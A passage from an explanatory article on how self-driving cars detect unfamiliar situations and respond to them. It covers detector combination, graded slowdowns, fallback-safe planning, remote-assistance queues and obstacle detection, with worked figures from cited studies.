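At two steps a second, the car would travel roughly 80 to 120 metres during the same delays. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in all three cases. By the paper's definition, that means one false alarm about every 29 steps, which is far too many for a car. In a separate simulation, in which each error group persisted for a while before switching, the delay was 11.2 steps and false alarms were about 2,200 steps apart, which is still less than four minutes at ten steps a second. Ordinary CUSUM did worse on both, with a delay of 18.7 steps and about 1,200 steps between false alarms.

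The OOD data were also artificial. Guo and Su altered recorded paths to cause large prediction errors while keeping the paths physically possible, so they knew exactly when each change began. Real drivers who behave strangely may produce different errors. Checking forecasts adds a further delay, because a car can check one only after the other road user has moved. If the error is an average over a forecast of several seconds, the car has to wait that long to calculate it.

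This monitor wouldn't help with the mattress, because the car would correctly predict that the mattress will stay where it is.

### Combining detectors

A car can also run several detectors at once. Suppose each has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, and their errors are independent. If the car raises an alarm when either of two detectors fires, it misses an OOD input only when both miss it, so the TPR rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The FPR also rises, to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If the car raises an alarm only when both fire, the TPR falls to 0.9² = 0.81 and the FPR to 0.01² = 0.0001. At ten frames a second, the car would falsely flag about 716 frames an hour under the first rule and 3.6 under the second.

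Two detectors still trade misses against false alarms, but adding a third can reduce both. If any two of the three must agree to raise an alarm, then compared with a single detector, the TPR rises to 0.972 and the FPR falls to 0.0003.

These results assume that the detectors make errors independently, which is hard to achieve. Two networks trained on the same street images may both label a flat grey mattress as tarmac, and low sun may cause false alarms in both. Suppose all the detectors miss the same 8% of OOD inputs, and half of each detector's false alarms come from scenes that trigger all of them. Each detector alone still has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, but combining them now helps much less.

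| Alarm rule | TPR if independent | FPR if independent | TPR with shared errors | FPR with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.92 | 0.015 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.88 | 0.005 |
| Any two of three | 0.972 | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.005 |

Adding detectors with the same blind spot cannot raise the true positive rate above 0.92, but adding one that uses a different physical signal, such as lidar, might.

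The April 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues tested stacked monitors, though for aircraft landing rather than driving. Its three monitors checked each image in turn and together caught about half of the runway detector's errors, but they also needlessly rejected about 30% of all images.

On the ordinary test images, the main problem was that each monitor was weak, not that the monitors shared blind spots. Judging by their individual results, fully independent monitors would together have caught 51% of the errors at an availability cost of 0.32. In the measurements, the combined monitors caught 48% at an availability cost of 0.31. The table is calculated from the published results.

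| Monitor | Flagged when the detector was wrong | Flagged when the detector was right |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors flagged correct results almost as often as wrong ones, so combining them mostly added false alarms. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

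Dependence did matter when they corrupted the images, because noise made the third monitor fail along with the network it was checking. They recommend filtering out obviously abnormal images before the network processes them, and using the monitor inside the network for subtler cases.

### Slowing down before stopping

A car can slow down slightly or leave a larger gap when the evidence for an alarm is weak, and brake hard only when the evidence is strong. Slowing from 110 to 90 km/h shortens the distance needed for a gentle stop from about 117 metres to 78. It also gives the detector more time to gather data on the object.

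The threshold rule extends to this case. A stronger response is worth using when the extra harm it prevents exceeds the extra harm it causes. Take the motorway example again, with one OOD frame in 100,000, a miss costing 10,000 units of harm and a needless hard stop costing 10. Suppose now that easing off prevents only 60% of the harm of a miss, and costs 1 when it is needless. With the best thresholds for each policy, the expected harm per 100,000 frames is

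| Policy | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| No detector | 10,000 |
| Hard braking only | 9,500 |
| Easing off only | 8,750 |
| Easing off, then hard braking on stronger evidence | 8,670 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from having a gentle response available. Adding hard braking helps only a little here because few OOD frames score high enough to justify it.

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) tested a graded response on a real racing car. The car drives between traffic cones, and a network sorts the track ahead into seven categories, from a hard left turn to a hard right. A controller scales the requested speed according to the entropy of the network's prediction. With seven categories, the entropy can be at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

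| Entropy | Speed allowed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle off |

On a regular track, the car ran at close to the requested speed for about the first 35 seconds, then slowed for harder turns. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for long periods and often nearly stopped. The car is meant to slow down in this way, but the paper reports its speeds, not whether it left the track less often.

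The controller also nearly stopped the car at times on the regular track, which on a motorway would be phantom braking. It did not always slow the car much for a serious error, either. When the network mistook a hard right turn for an easy left, the average entropy was 2.31, at which the controller still allows 80% of full speed. Scaling the response to the score makes each false alarm less disruptive, but it can't correct a score that is too low.

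Other designs adjust the car's safety margins. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses the disagreement within an ensemble to measure uncertainty, and limits a learned driver's actions more strictly as uncertainty rises.

### Keeping a safe way out

A fallback is useful only if the car can still carry it out when the alarm comes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a planner with this condition built in. At every step, it calculates a normal plan and an emergency plan. The emergency plan must reach a safe state within a set time, using only measurements that don't depend on the learned perception model. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the car can still switch to the emergency plan if an alarm goes off after that action.

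In one simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road, and its fallback is to land. The planner first keeps a landing area on the near side within reach. The drone slows down and commits to crossing only once it has found a path that lets it land on the far side. With a simpler planner that looks for a landing place only after the camera system has failed, the drone lands in the road.

A car with a planner like this might not follow slow traffic into a tunnel that has no hard shoulder, or might wait before a level crossing until there was room on the other side. The drawback is slower driving on every trip, including the great majority with no alarm. Engineers also have to choose how much perception error the normal plan should tolerate. Allowing more makes the car drive more cautiously all the time, while allowing less makes it use its fallback more often.

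The method includes a limit on misses, which ordinary driving data can't provide. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone record trial runs in which perception fails and keep only the first moment of failure from each. This avoids the problem of neighbouring frames, because separate runs can be independent. If N runs contain a failure, the chance of missing a new one is at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where δ is a risk level the engineer chooses and D measures how much the new failures differ from the recorded ones. A useful guarantee of no more than 5% misses needs at least 20 recorded failures, and 1% needs at least 100. But D is zero only if the conditions stay the same. Twenty failures in rain give no guarantee about a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

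Their tests used simulated drones and a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, not cars. The guarantee also assumes that the backup measurements are always right. Speed sensors may be almost that reliable, but a car that has to reach the hard shoulder must also detect anything parked there.

### Remote help as a queue

When the evidence is weak, a car can also ask a person for help, but this works only if someone is free to answer. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do.

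Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The workers respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. The median one-way connection delay was 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 to those abroad. Remote help is therefore too slow for emergencies, since a car at 43 mph travels almost 10 metres while a message goes abroad and back, not counting the time the worker needs to understand the scene.

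Suppose many cars in one city ask for help at once during a power cut. All 70 workers are helping them, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the workers can answer 140 requests a minute. After getting an answer, each car drives for a minute before it reaches another dark traffic light and asks again.

- With 100 cars, there are about 67 requests a minute, so a car rarely has to wait for a worker.
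- With 210 cars, there are 140 requests a minute, and every worker is busy.
- With 700 cars, each car gets an answer only once every five minutes. It drives for one of those minutes and stands still for four.

Beyond 210 cars, every additional 100 adds about 43 seconds to everyone's wait. Real queues are worse, because stopped cars block others and requests take longer to resolve in a traffic jam. The backlog Waymo described after the San Francisco power cut was an example of this problem.

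More workers would help, but most would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could instead make its cars request help less often as the queue grows, which amounts to raising the alarm threshold. The order in which workers respond also matters. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that workers may have to free particular cars first when robotaxis block one another. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

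Companies also plan for requests that get no answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Pulling over is easy for one truck but hard for hundreds of robotaxis looking for kerb space in the same district.

Outsiders can't calculate how close any company is to its limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

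### Detecting obstacles without naming them

In the mattress example, the car only has to detect that something solid is in its path, without identifying the object or determining whether its training data contained a mattress. A detector for any shape that rises above the road would treat a mattress, a ladder and a fallen tree alike, so none of them would have to count as OOD.

Distance makes this harder. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 100 metres, neighbouring beams are 35 centimetres apart, so a mattress 20 centimetres thick could lie between them and reflect neither. At 50 metres the gap is 17 centimetres, so at least one beam should hit the mattress, but a car at 110 km/h needs well over 100 metres to stop gently.

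Detecting obstacles by shape alone can also cause false alarms, because a drifting plastic bag, a cloud of steam or a heap of leaves can register as an obstacle. A car can safely ignore these only if it can roughly identify them. Engineers could program the car to ignore anything below a certain height, but they would have to choose that height, and a low steel beam can do more damage than a tall cardboard box.

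Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, propose sorting objects into "harmful" and "harmless" instead of naming them. They would like the label to reflect what an object could do to the car, but their first version uses only its position. It marks out a danger zone ahead of the car, angled according to the steering, with a length in metres of

2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance

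An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies in the zone. A network learns to predict these labels from camera images, lidar data, speed and steering angle. The researchers trained it on 33,802 samples from the CARLA driving simulator, then tested it on scenes that also contained 11 new kinds of object, such as a hay bale, a mailbox and a barrel.

The results are given as average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. For harmful objects, it was 0.79 on familiar kinds and 0.65 on new ones. For harmless objects, it fell from 0.83 to 0.34. This larger drop is partly due to the scoring, which counted every detection that matched no object as an error on the new kinds. Without those detections, the scores on new kinds were 0.71 for harmful objects and 0.73 for harmless ones. The most common error was to call an object harmful a frame or two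 early, which is a fairly safe mistake.

These results suggest that a network can find some unfamiliar objects without having a name for them. They don't show that it can judge danger, because the labels came from a formula that the car could calculate directly once it had found the object. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes v²/8 metres, which is longer than 2v at any speed above 16 metres per second (58 km/h). On faster roads, the minimum safe distance would have to make up the difference, or an object could still be labelled harmless when the car should already be braking. A child running towards the road is also labelled harmless until the child enters the zone.

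### When the road ahead looks clear

Obstacle detection can't help when the danger is not an object in the car's path. Flood water and black ice can be as flat as the road. A car can fit between the widely spaced cones that close a lane, or past police who are holding back traffic. A new type of sign may change who has priority without blocking anyone. In these cases, the car has to recognize a rule, a surface or a person's intention.

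Combining detectors or waiting for more evidence may not help if every object in view is familiar and every anomaly score is low. Slowing down gives the car more time, but no information about what an officer's raised hand means. A remote worker might know, but can also be wrong. For example, passing a school bus with its stop sign extended is illegal, even if the road beside it is clear. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car passed such a bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject a worker's suggestions, but this car didn't.
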